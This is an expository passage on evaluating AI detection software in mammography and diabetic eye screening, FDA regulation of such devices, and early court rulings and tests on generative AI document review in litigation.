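The most likely reason for the poor results is the number of false marks. In a test described in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software made an average of 2.8 marks per case. It marked something in 82% of the cases without cancer, so the presence of a mark was almost no help to a radiologist judging whether a patient had cancer, and only the mark's exact location could be useful.

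Lehman's group calculated that, even on the optimistic assumption that CAD increased the number of cancers found by about 20%, it would reveal one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened. It would also make between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year would therefore have to look at 4,000 to 8,000 false marks to find two useful ones, and a radiologist used to dismissing marks may well dismiss those two.

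Radiologists who take the marks more seriously find more cancers but also call back more women who don't have cancer. In the test with 2.8 marks per case, nineteen radiologists read difficult films on which radiologists had previously seen nothing suspicious. With CAD they recognized cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but they also called back 23.9% of the cases without cancer instead of 16.9%. If the same changes occurred among 10,000 women, 50 of them with cancer, radiologists would find about five more cancers but make nearly 700 more needless callbacks, which is too many for a clinic.

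Over-reliance is harder to see. The approval argument assumed that radiologists would read as carefully as before, but someone who expects help may search less thoroughly, which could cancel the benefit. By the FDA's own figures, a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, and the marks reveal eight more. But Second Look marked only 85% of the cancers that radiologists had found by screening, so about 12 of the 80 would have no mark. If the radiologist now overlooked eight of those 12, the total would return to 80.

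There is some evidence that radiologists make the mistake the ImageChecker manual warns against. In a reader study led by Stephen Taplin, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had failed to mark it, at least when the lesion contained no calcifications.

Radiologists could also ignore the instructions by switching on the marks before they had finished reading or by hurrying through the first reading. The large American studies recorded whether clinics used CAD but not the order in which radiologists worked, so they can't show how common this was. A busy clinic has a reason to skip the unaided reading, because reading once with the marks visible is quicker than reading twice.

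Studies that enforce the proper order, in which radiologists record their decision before seeing CAD's marks, can make CAD look better than it is. In Freer and Ulissey's study, which used this order, radiologists found 41 cancers unaided and eight more with CAD, an increase of about 20%. But this design can only show a gain, because the radiologists couldn't withdraw any of the 41 after seeing the marks. If they were less careful the first time because they knew CAD would follow, CAD would get credit for cancers they would otherwise have found themselves.

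According to the Hologic manual, the software is better at finding calcifications than masses. Calcifications are often a sign of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are still confined to a milk duct and may never become dangerous. In Lehman's study, radiologists found 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women with CAD and 0.9 without it, but CAD didn't help them find more invasive cancers. Fenton's group warned in 2011 that CAD "may have little or no impact on breast cancer mortality", as MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy* reported.

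### The case for keeping CAD

Matthew Gromet, a defender of CAD, compared different ways of reading 231,221 mammograms and found that CAD increased a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in callbacks. He argued in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* that most American practices could not afford a second reader, and that CAD seemed to offer patients a comparable benefit. This is a sensible reply to Sickles, who thought another radiologist would be better, but it is less convincing against Lehman's study, which found that CAD brought no benefit over one radiologist working alone.

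Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, blamed the design of existing products and expected CAD to become more important as it improved. Fenton's first study covered clinics that had only just bought the software, so inexperience could also have explained its results. Lehman's group tested this explanation by leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD, and the results were the same.

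A better objection concerns what the studies counted as a miss. Suppose a cancer is barely visible on a mammogram in 2005, the radiologist overlooks it, and another radiologist finds it at the next screening in 2006. A study of old films would count the 2005 reading as a miss. Lehman's study would count it as correct, because it counted a miss only if the cancer was found within a year and before the next screening. If CAD had revealed the cancer in 2005, the woman would have learned of it a year earlier, but the sensitivity figure would hardly have changed. The clinic studies could therefore understate the benefit that the approval studies had claimed.

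If computer-aided detection (CAD) led to earlier diagnoses, fewer cancers should appear between screenings, and the invasive cancers that radiologists find should be smaller and less advanced. Lehman's group found more cancers between screenings with CAD (0.76 per 1,000 women) than without it (0.62), though the difference may be due to chance. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that Fenton's 2011 study found no improvement in the size or stage of invasive tumors, or in whether they had spread to the lymph nodes. Any earlier diagnoses from CAD were probably too few to matter much.

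In 2015 Fenton called on Medicare to stop covering CAD. Medicare later stopped paying for it separately and included it in the price of a mammogram. The software remained on the market because it was approved as an aid, and the FDA does not withdraw a product merely because it is less useful than its maker had hoped.

### Testing the reader and the software together

In 2012 the FDA published guidance on how makers should test CAD for medical images. It recommended measuring how radiologists perform with the software, in what researchers call a multi-reader, multi-case study:

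1. The maker collects images for which the correct answer is known, from a biopsy for example. The set usually contains a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does, so that the study can be smaller. The software must not have trained on these images.
2. Several radiologists read the images both with and without the software. If it is meant for use after an unaided reading, they can do this in one session. If the marks are visible from the start, they read the images on two occasions, weeks apart, so that they don't remember them.
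3. Each radiologist rates how suspicious each case is. The researchers then compare the areas under the ROC curves with and without the software.

Testing radiologists as they use the software deals with the main weakness of the old-film studies, because the radiologists have to respond to real marks, including false ones. It can also show whether they do worse with the software. But they know that they are taking part in a test, that cancer is common in it and that no patient will suffer from their mistakes. The test is also too short to show whether they will become careless after using the software for years.

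In February 2020 the FDA moved ImageChecker and similar products from class III to class II, so a competitor now needs only 510(k) clearance. The new rule, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, still limits the software to helping a clinician. Manufacturers may not sell it to replace a radiologist's review, to decide which patients a doctor should see first, or to recommend a diagnosis.

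In one respect, the lower class requires better evidence than the FDA had for ImageChecker in 1998. Makers must show that the software improves readers' performance among the kind of patients it is meant for, with enough cases to assess important subgroups. They must also describe situations in which it may fail. But they have some choice in how they show the improvement, since the rule lists tests of the software alone and side-by-side comparisons as well as reader studies, "as applicable".

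A reader study of MammoScreen, a newer program, shows the kind of result that can now support a product. Fourteen radiologists read 240 cases, and the area under the curve rose from 0.769 to 0.798 with the program's help, according to Innolitics. This means the chance that a radiologist would rate a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one rose by about three percentage points. Because radiologists see this program's marks while they read, not afterwards, the old argument that an aid can only add findings no longer applies, and the case for the program's safety depends much more on the reader study.

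The same study tested MammoScreen without a radiologist. It scored 0.79, almost exactly what the radiologists achieved with its help.

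## Replacing the reader: targets fixed in advance and control of later changes

MammoScreen's score on its own raises the question of whether a clinic still needs the radiologist. Software *replaces* a reader when a case can go through without a look that a person would otherwise have given it. The replacement can take two forms:

- **Full replacement.** Nobody checks the case before the patient gets the result. AutoPap did this in 1998 for up to a quarter of a laboratory's Pap smears.
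- **Partial replacement.** Many European screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, and the software takes the place of one of them.

The same product could replace one of two readers in Sweden but the only reader in most American clinics.

When software replaces the reader, no one checks its results for misses before they affect the patient. The maker therefore has to show how often the software is right on its own, in the kind of clinic that will use it, and what happens to the cases it cannot read.

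### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and a leading cause of blindness in American adults of working age. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR is a program that uses retinal photographs taken by staff at an ordinary doctor's office and reports within seconds whether the patient should see an eye specialist. The FDA authorized IDx-DR in April 2018 through the De Novo route.

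Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the study behind that decision, which the maker, IDx, paid for:

1. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. Partway through, they began seeking out people with high blood sugar, so that the trial would include enough patients with the disease.
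2. Employees who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training. They took two pictures of each eye, and the software reported whether it had detected "more than mild" retinopathy.
3. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a different camera, as well as a scan that shows swelling in the retina.
4. Three experts at a reading center in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the software's answers. Their grades were the reference standard.

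An outside company locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from IDx until it was over. The reading center produced a complete grade for 852 people:

| Software's answer | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| No result | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity was 89.5%, excluding the 33 people without a result. Adjusting for the extra high-risk patients changes these figures to 87.2% and 90.7%. The software missed one of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

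The 33 patients had no result because the system has a reject option, which withholds a result when the pictures are too poor. The employee could try three times, then widen the pupils with eye drops and try three more times. Nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops. Those who still had no result were at least as likely as the others to have the disease. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the doctor's office should retest them or refer them to a specialist at once. If the office refers them all, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) reach a specialist, compared with 173 (83%) if it sends them home.

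Another 40 people had no complete grade from the reading center. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all of them, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%.

An almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to less skilled photographers, less selected patients, and a reference standard based on better images than the software received. The laboratory result alone would have given the FDA a much too favorable idea of the product.

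The FDA also reasoned that each error would do little harm. A false alarm sends patients to an eye examination they should have every year anyway. A miss delays treatment, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the next test may catch it. The agency added that some patients whose disease the test missed would see an eye doctor as usual. This is the weakest part of its reasoning, because the case for IDx-DR is that so many patients don't go to an eye doctor, and those whose test found nothing may be even less likely to go.

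A specialist might also notice other diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five. It was not designed to find glaucoma, as stated on its label. Liability for a missed diagnosis also changes when no doctor reads the image. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer takes on this liability by contract, which is unusual.

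### Fixed targets and non-inferiority margins

IDx-DR had to beat a *fixed target*, one set before the trial that doesn't depend on how well anyone else does. The whole confidence interval for its score had to lie above the target, because a mediocre program could score above it by luck.

The FDA's summary gives the thresholds as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the statistical test only required IDx to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. IDx had assumed the higher figures when it calculated how many patients to enroll. The software found 173 of the 198 diseased patients. By a simple binomial calculation, it needed at least 161 to show with 97.5% confidence that its sensitivity was above 75%, and it would have needed 179 to show that it was above 85%. Its specificity would have passed at either threshold.

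A later competitor, AEYE-DS, had targets of 82% and 87%, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, so two products for the same job can have different targets.

A *non-inferiority margin* is the largest shortfall that the researchers will accept compared with current practice. Suppose two radiologists are the current practice, and the researchers will accept a loss of up to five percentage points of sensitivity if software replaces one of them. Here are three possible results:

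| Change in sensitivity with software | 95% confidence interval | Within the margin? |
|---|---:|---|
| 2 points lower | 7 lower to 3 higher | Not shown |
| 2 points lower | 3.5 lower to 0.5 lower | Yes |
| 1 point higher | 6 lower to 8 higher | Not shown |

The second program passes even though it is almost certainly worse than the radiologists, because the loss is within the five-point margin. The third appears better than the radiologists but fails, because the study was too small to rule out a loss of more than five points. "Non-inferior" therefore doesn't mean "equal", and the test makes sense only if saving the reader's time justifies losing up to five points.

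These are versions of the absolute and comparative standards that courts considered for document review. A fixed target made sense for IDx-DR because many of its patients would otherwise have had no examination, and the trial didn't need a group of doctors for comparison. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale, but those studies involved different patients.

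Whether software meets a fixed target depends heavily on the reference standard, as it does with a required recall in document review. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The first radiologist's sensitivity was only 43.7%, presumably because the long follow-up included many cancers that were hard or impossible to see at the time of screening. The software's sensitivity was 54.1%. Both would have failed a target of 75%, but comparing them shows that the software did better.

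### The Swedish trial

Three recent studies of deep-learning software for mammograms gave it very different amounts of responsibility:

| Study | How researchers compared the methods | What the software settled | Fewest radiologists per mammogram |
|---|---|---|---:|
| MASAI, Sweden | Women assigned at random | Whether one or two radiologists would read | 1 |
| PRAIM, Germany | Radiologists chose when to use it | Nothing by itself | 2 |
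| AITIC, Spain | Both methods on the same exams | Which exams radiologists could skip | 0 |

In the MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software. Earlier results showed 44% less reading and 29% more cancers found with the software, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

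Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some might never have caused harm. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. If the software sends too many dangerous cases to a single reader, interval cancers should increase.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published that result in January 2026. The trial had randomly assigned 105,934 women, and its margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers with the software. For 100,000 women, the arithmetic is:

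- The control group had 176 interval cancers, so the margin allowed about 211.
- The software group had 155, or 12% fewer.
- The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, which is about 114 to 208.

The trial passed because 208 is below 211, which is rather close, and the data are also compatible with no improvement. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that the method reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which is more than the trial showed. About 82 women had later diagnoses with the method, against 93 without it.

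Other results were more clearly favorable. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The software group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or that were larger than two centimeters or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively. The gain in sensitivity came from invasive cancers, not from cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which is the opposite of the pattern with older CAD.

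On low-risk mammograms, the software replaced the second radiologist but not the first, so a comment published in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* is only partly right to describe it as support and not a substitute for the radiologist. Because the software both sorted and marked the mammograms, the trial can't show how much each contributed to the benefit. A hospital with a different product, or with less experienced radiologists reading alone, might not get the same result.

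### The German study

PRAIM was much larger, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites, but it was not randomized (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose, exam by exam, whether to use the software. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used it.

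The software tagged 57% of the exams as "normal" before anyone read them. If a radiologist judged an exam normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net prompted a second look. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert. Because it appeared only after the first decision, there were far fewer distracting marks than with older CAD. Radiologists saw the alert on 2,233 exams and accepted it on 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer.

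After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women with the software. It easily met the 10% margins for both detection and callbacks.

The result depends heavily on the adjustment. Before it, the figures were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists habitually read the "normal" exams in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones. This left more of the cancers in the control group and forced the researchers to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to exams that could plausibly have ended up in either group. Several other methods produced similar results, but a randomized trial would not have had this problem.

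More than half of the extra cancers were confined to the ducts. The rate of these cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. The study had no figures yet for interval cancers, so we can't tell from it whether finding the extra cancers helped the women.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the exams tagged "normal". Radiologists would have had 57% less to read and would have called back 15% fewer women than the control group. Screening would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 tagged exams, about one per 7,700 exams.

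But the true number of missed cancers may be higher. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers in the 107,164 exams that the software would have tagged as normal, or one in 4,300. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, but we would expect this result if the tag made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged exam and 30 on one with neither a tag nor an alert. If they were less careful, counting only the cancers they caught in tagged exams would make the software look safer than it is.

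### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

The Spanish trial, AITIC, tested this directly on 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, radiologists skipped the exams that the software rated low-risk and read the rest with its help. This cut their work by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 exams, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. But AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that callbacks also rose by nearly 15%. Both increases came from ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a kind of three-dimensional mammogram, detection and callbacks stayed about the same, and workload fell just as much.

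Because more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, letting software clear low-risk exams without a radiologist is attractive. But if the software wrongly rates an exam as low-risk, nobody will look at it until the woman develops symptoms or comes back for her next screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement. MASAI's interval-cancer results came too late for that review, but they don't change its conclusion, since a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial.

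### Changing the software after approval

All these figures come from particular versions of a product. IDx locked its software for the trial. The maker of the PRAIM software updated it ten times during the study and changed the underlying models three times, so the German results are an average over several versions.

In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. Updating IDx-DR from version 2.0 to 2.3 required a new 510(k), which took 269 days, according to Innolitics. A change of camera can matter as much as a change of algorithm. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study the company ran at eight practices for a handheld camera that captured less of the retina.

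Nine months is a long wait for a correction to software that is missing disease. The FDA's answer is the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes future changes in its original application and the agency approves them in advance. The FDA finalized its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. A plan has three parts, as Jha, in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, sets out. Imagine a company that wants its mammogram software to work with a new brand of X-ray machine:

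- **Description of modifications.** The company will retrain the model on images from that brand. The purpose of the software will stay the same.
- **Modification protocol.** This covers how the company will develop, test and release the change. It might promise to test the new version on 500 cancers that it has never used before, and to release it only if sensitivity is no more than two points below the old one's.
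- **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks. Retraining might, for instance, make the software worse on the machines it already handles, so the test must include those too.

The company can then release the update without a new application, but anything outside the plan still needs review. Plans can accompany all three kinds of application: premarket approval, 510(k) and De Novo (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

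If the protocol allows each update to lose two percentage points of sensitivity compared with the *previous* version, five updates could take sensitivity from 85% to 75% without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the version the FDA authorized would prevent this. The company also needs fresh test cases, for the same reason a legal team can't reuse a validation sample after correcting its software.

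### Watching the software in use

Performance can change even if nobody modifies the software. When researchers ran Google's program live at 12 British sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that the program needed a new cut-off score.

A clinic can notice a change in how often software flags exams much more easily than a drop in the share of cancers it finds. If software that normally flags 10% of exams starts to flag 12%, a clinic will have about 240 flagged exams out of 2,000 instead of 200. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it shows only that something has changed. If an update reduces the software's sensitivity from 85% to 75% at a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year, 60 of them with cancer, the software will find about 45 cancers instead of 51. Ordinary yearly variation could easily hide that difference.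 Detecting it would require results from many clinics and a wait for the missed cancers to appear.

### The proposal to skip FDA review

These limits were part of a dispute over whether monitoring could replace review. In October 2025, the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, an Australian imaging company. The proposal would have let a maker with clearance for one product sell new ones of the same general type without another 510(k). It covered four types of radiology software that detect, diagnose or prioritize.

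Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes Harrison.ai calling existing policies "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI". Under the company's proposal, makers would have had to monitor their products, disclose more about them and train users, and the FDA could still have carried out audits and received reports of harm, according to its press release, *Harrison.ai submits FDA petition to increase US access to innovative radiology AI*. Harrison.ai also argued in the petition that radiologists would readily notice if a product became less safe or effective, because they see the images themselves.

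Most of the 45 or more comments opposed the exemption. The radiologists' society RSNA objected that it would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones, and that makers had developed most imaging models on past data without prospective trials. The American College of Radiology took a middle position. AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition* lists the conditions the college wanted if the FDA went ahead, such as narrower eligibility and properly qualified users.

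The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, summarizes its reasons:

- One clearance does not show that a company will develop its next product well. The agency looked at every application it had cleared under one CAD product code over several years. It had put all of them on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance tests or results, and many came from companies with earlier authorizations.
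- Software that detects lesions and software that diagnoses them need different tests, so experience with one may not carry over to the other.
- Radiologists often can't tell whether the software is right about a particular patient. On a screening mammogram, it may take a biopsy to find out.
- The makers would have judged the risks and chosen the monitoring themselves, and the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate their plans.

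The first reason is good evidence that review finds faults in applications, though a hold doesn't prove that the product would have harmed anyone. Harrison.ai could also fairly say that the FDA counts the harm from bad products but not the harm from delaying useful ones. But the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI products in 2025, so the process was hardly stopping the industry. The agency also suggested that companies use change control plans to get some of the flexibility they wanted.

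That was still the position in the fall of 2026. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, but it continued to review imaging software. In September it gave 510(k) clearance to a chest X-ray program built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026).

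The petition's argument about radiologists was already doubtful for software that assists them, because they so easily dismissed the older programs' correct marks. It would not apply at all to software that selects which images go unread.

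## Generative AI as document reviewer: the first rulings and tests

A language model that reviews documents for a lawsuit can decide whether each one is responsive, with lawyers checking only a sample of its decisions. This gives it the same authority as software that clears mammograms no radiologist reads. In the summer of 2026, two magistrate judges in the same federal district in California signed orders about this kind of review. One refused to make a company disclose its software's error rates, and the other approved an agreement in which both sides promised to disclose theirs.

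### A written prompt instead of training examples

With TAR, lawyers show the software what they want by coding examples. In generative AI review, they describe it in writing. For the million emails in our contract dispute, the work would run roughly like this:

1. A lawyer writes a prompt that explains the dispute, lists the main people and companies, and defines what makes an email responsive.
2. Lawyers code a sample of emails, and the model labels the same ones.
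3. The lawyer studies the disagreements and revises the prompt. If the model has selected complaints about a different contract, for instance, a new sentence can exclude them.
4. When the labels are good enough, the model goes through the whole collection.
5. People check a fresh random sample of the labels, including labels on emails that the model rejected.

The best-known product in the disputes so far is Relativity's aiR for Review. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, it runs on OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts and works from the text extracted from each document. It returns a recommendation, a rationale and citations to the passages it relied on. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that it also gives a relevance score and a short argument against its own answer.

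Lawyers were already writing review protocols, which are instructions for human reviewers and can run from a few pages to dozens. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study with GPT-4, tested whether a protocol could serve as the prompt in a live case. A prompt is easier to inspect than a seed set because another lawyer can read it and notice if it defines responsiveness too narrowly.

### LinkedIn's 204,444 documents

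In *Schulte v. LinkedIn Corp.*, LinkedIn Premium subscribers accuse the company of monopolizing professional social networking and overcharging them. According to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), the ESI protocol the parties negotiated in 2023 did not cover generative AI, but it required each side to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out nonresponsive documents.

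On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and announced that aiR would review the documents those searches found. According to HaystackID's *“Search, Forward” with AI*, the plaintiffs asked about training documents, error rates, recall and precision. They also asked how LinkedIn would settle conflicts between the software and its attorneys, and whether the software would only rank documents or make the final decisions. LinkedIn replied that it had used no seed or training set, that aiR would make the final responsiveness decisions, and that people would check samples from each category of aiR's answers. It declined to disclose more.

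The plaintiffs then asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler for three things:

- a ban on using the search strings before aiR;
- an order to run aiR on all the files of the 19 employees whose documents LinkedIn had agreed to search;
- disclosure of elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking aiR's answers.

Beeler refused all three in an order signed on June 30 and docketed on July 1. On the search strings, she followed two earlier TAR rulings that had allowed lawyers to narrow a collection with keywords first. The plaintiffs had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow. Dropping the strings would also have been expensive, because the files of just two employees came to about 800 gigabytes and those of all 19 would have totaled several terabytes. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court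 if the two sides could not agree.

This was a reasonable answer to a general complaint about keywords. But the plaintiffs had a real concern, since checking aiR's answers can't reveal what the keywords excluded. Both sides would have learned more from a random sample of the excluded documents than from discussing how the keywords were worded.

Beeler treated the request for error figures as *discovery on discovery*, a demand for information about how an opponent searched for evidence rather than for the evidence itself. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her two reasons for denying it. First, the protocol required LinkedIn only to disclose that it would use TAR. She considered aiR "a form of Technology Assisted Review", so LinkedIn had done this and more. Second, a party seeking discovery on discovery must point to a "specific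 deficiency" in what its opponent has produced, a test she took from the 2024 decision *Taylor v. Google*. The plaintiffs had cited only the number of documents aiR would review, 204,444, which she held was not enough.

The second reason leaves the requesting party with a familiar problem. The party must show a deficiency before it can see the elusion estimate that would best reveal one. Broken email threads or gaps in the dates can expose a careless search, but they do little to show that a model consistently misreads one kind of document.

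Judges dislike discovery on discovery because it rarely bears on the merits and can cost more than it is worth. The cost of calculating the figures was a weak objection here because LinkedIn already had people checking samples of aiR's answers. LinkedIn may have had more to fear from the arguments that would follow over the figures.

The plaintiffs never challenged LinkedIn's decision to let aiR make the final decision on responsiveness, so Beeler did not rule on whether the software was accurate enough, and the order sets no acceptable error rate. Andrew Peck, the now-retired judge in *Da Silva Moore*, and Reema Holz, his colleague at DLA Piper, call *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI making the final decision, according to ComplexDiscovery. (A webinar notice from Xira lists *EEOC v. Tesla* among the first to allow generative AI review for responsiveness.) "Accept"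 slightly overstates the ruling, because nobody disputed the point. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes it more accurately, noting that the court neither announced its approval of AI nor gave the tool extra scrutiny.

### What the parties in *James v. Cerebras* agreed to disclose

About a week later, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman, who had handled the validation dispute in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, signed a very different order, an ESI protocol that the parties had negotiated, with a separate appendix for generative AI. The order came in a lawsuit by authors who allege that Cerebras, an AI chip maker, trained its Cerebras-GPT models on pirated books.

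eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* dates the order to July 7, while Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, gives July 6. Either way it came after *Schulte*, although Minerva26 reverses the order.

A party that lets AI decide what to produce must do the following, among other things:

- **Identify the system.** It discloses each model, its version and where it runs.
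- **Describe the documents.** It explains how it chose the documents for the AI, including any earlier keyword search, and how it will review file types that the AI cannot handle.
- **Disclose the prompts.** The other side receives every prompt, and any change to one within three business days. A party may withhold a truly proprietary prompt, but opposing lawyers can still inspect it in confidence.
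- **Sample the discard set.** The sample must be large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. The party then reports prevalence, recall, precision and elusion.
- **Respond to high elusion.** If elusion exceeds 3%, the party must confer with its opponent and take corrective measures.
- **Check for errors peculiar to generative AI.** These include hallucination, where the model invents something that is not in the document. A person must confirm every decision on privilege.

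The protocol also addresses the LinkedIn plaintiffs' concern. A party that wants to run keywords before the AI must say so in advance, compare the number of documents found with and without the keywords, and let its opponent sample the documents that the keywords and AI together excluded.

Twigger, a discovery lawyer, writes that her first reaction was "I would never agree to any of this." The federal rules do not require a party to hand over its prompts or elusion rate. She guesses that the lawyers wanted to avoid fighting over each question separately, since some of those defending Cerebras also defend OpenAI, which had lost many such fights. The work is considerable, since a margin of error of two percentage points requires coding about 2,400 documents. Twigger also asks whether a party must report every update to a hosted model, which could mean very many reports.

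### What a 3% limit lets through

The elusion limit is the weakest part of the agreement. Suppose a party has 100,000 documents, of which 4% are responsive. Its model selects 5,000 and discards 95,000. If elusion is 3%, the discard set contains 2,850 of the 4,000 responsive documents. The model has found only 1,150, a recall of about 29%, yet the party has stayed within the limit.

Choosing 5,000 documents at random would have given an elusion of about 4%, so a model could meet the limit here by doing little better than chance. If only 2% of the documents were responsive, a model that discarded the whole collection would have an elusion of 2% and would pass. The same limit can be strict when a large share of the collection is responsive.

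The *Cerebras* parties have some protection, because they must also report recall and the opponent would see the 29%. But the duty to take corrective measures depends on elusion. In the first example, a recall of 75% would require an elusion of about 1%. Lawyers who copy the protocol would do better to set a trigger for recall as well, or to choose the elusion limit after estimating prevalence.

### The Redgrave comparison

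Neither order contains evidence of how well the software works. The most discussed test so far appears in a June 2026 working paper by Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave. They took 45,004 documents from the public archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was responsive if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Deciding whether a document met this definition often takes legal judgment.

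One lawyer wrote the prompts for aiR. A team of 24 junior reviewers worked through the same collection with Relativity's older machine-learning tool, which chose the order in which they read. A senior expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the other results, and marked 73 as responsive. The hours below come from Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, and the other figures from Cormack and Grossman (the counts follow from their percentages):

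| | aiR | Older tool with reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found, of the expert's 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| 95% confidence interval for recall | 78% to 94% | 52% to 75% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Hours of work | 18 | 1,123 |

On its blog, Relativity presents the result as faster review that is also more complete. The intervals for recall do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Cormack and Grossman, who reanalyzed Redgrave's data in October, argue that the two processes were doing different jobs. The older process selected a document only if the software put it forward *and* a junior reviewer agreed that it was responsive. With aiR, the software's answer was final. They therefore calculated recall for both tools under each rule:

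| Who makes the final decision | aiR | Older tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Junior reviewers | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| The software | 87.7% | 97.2% |

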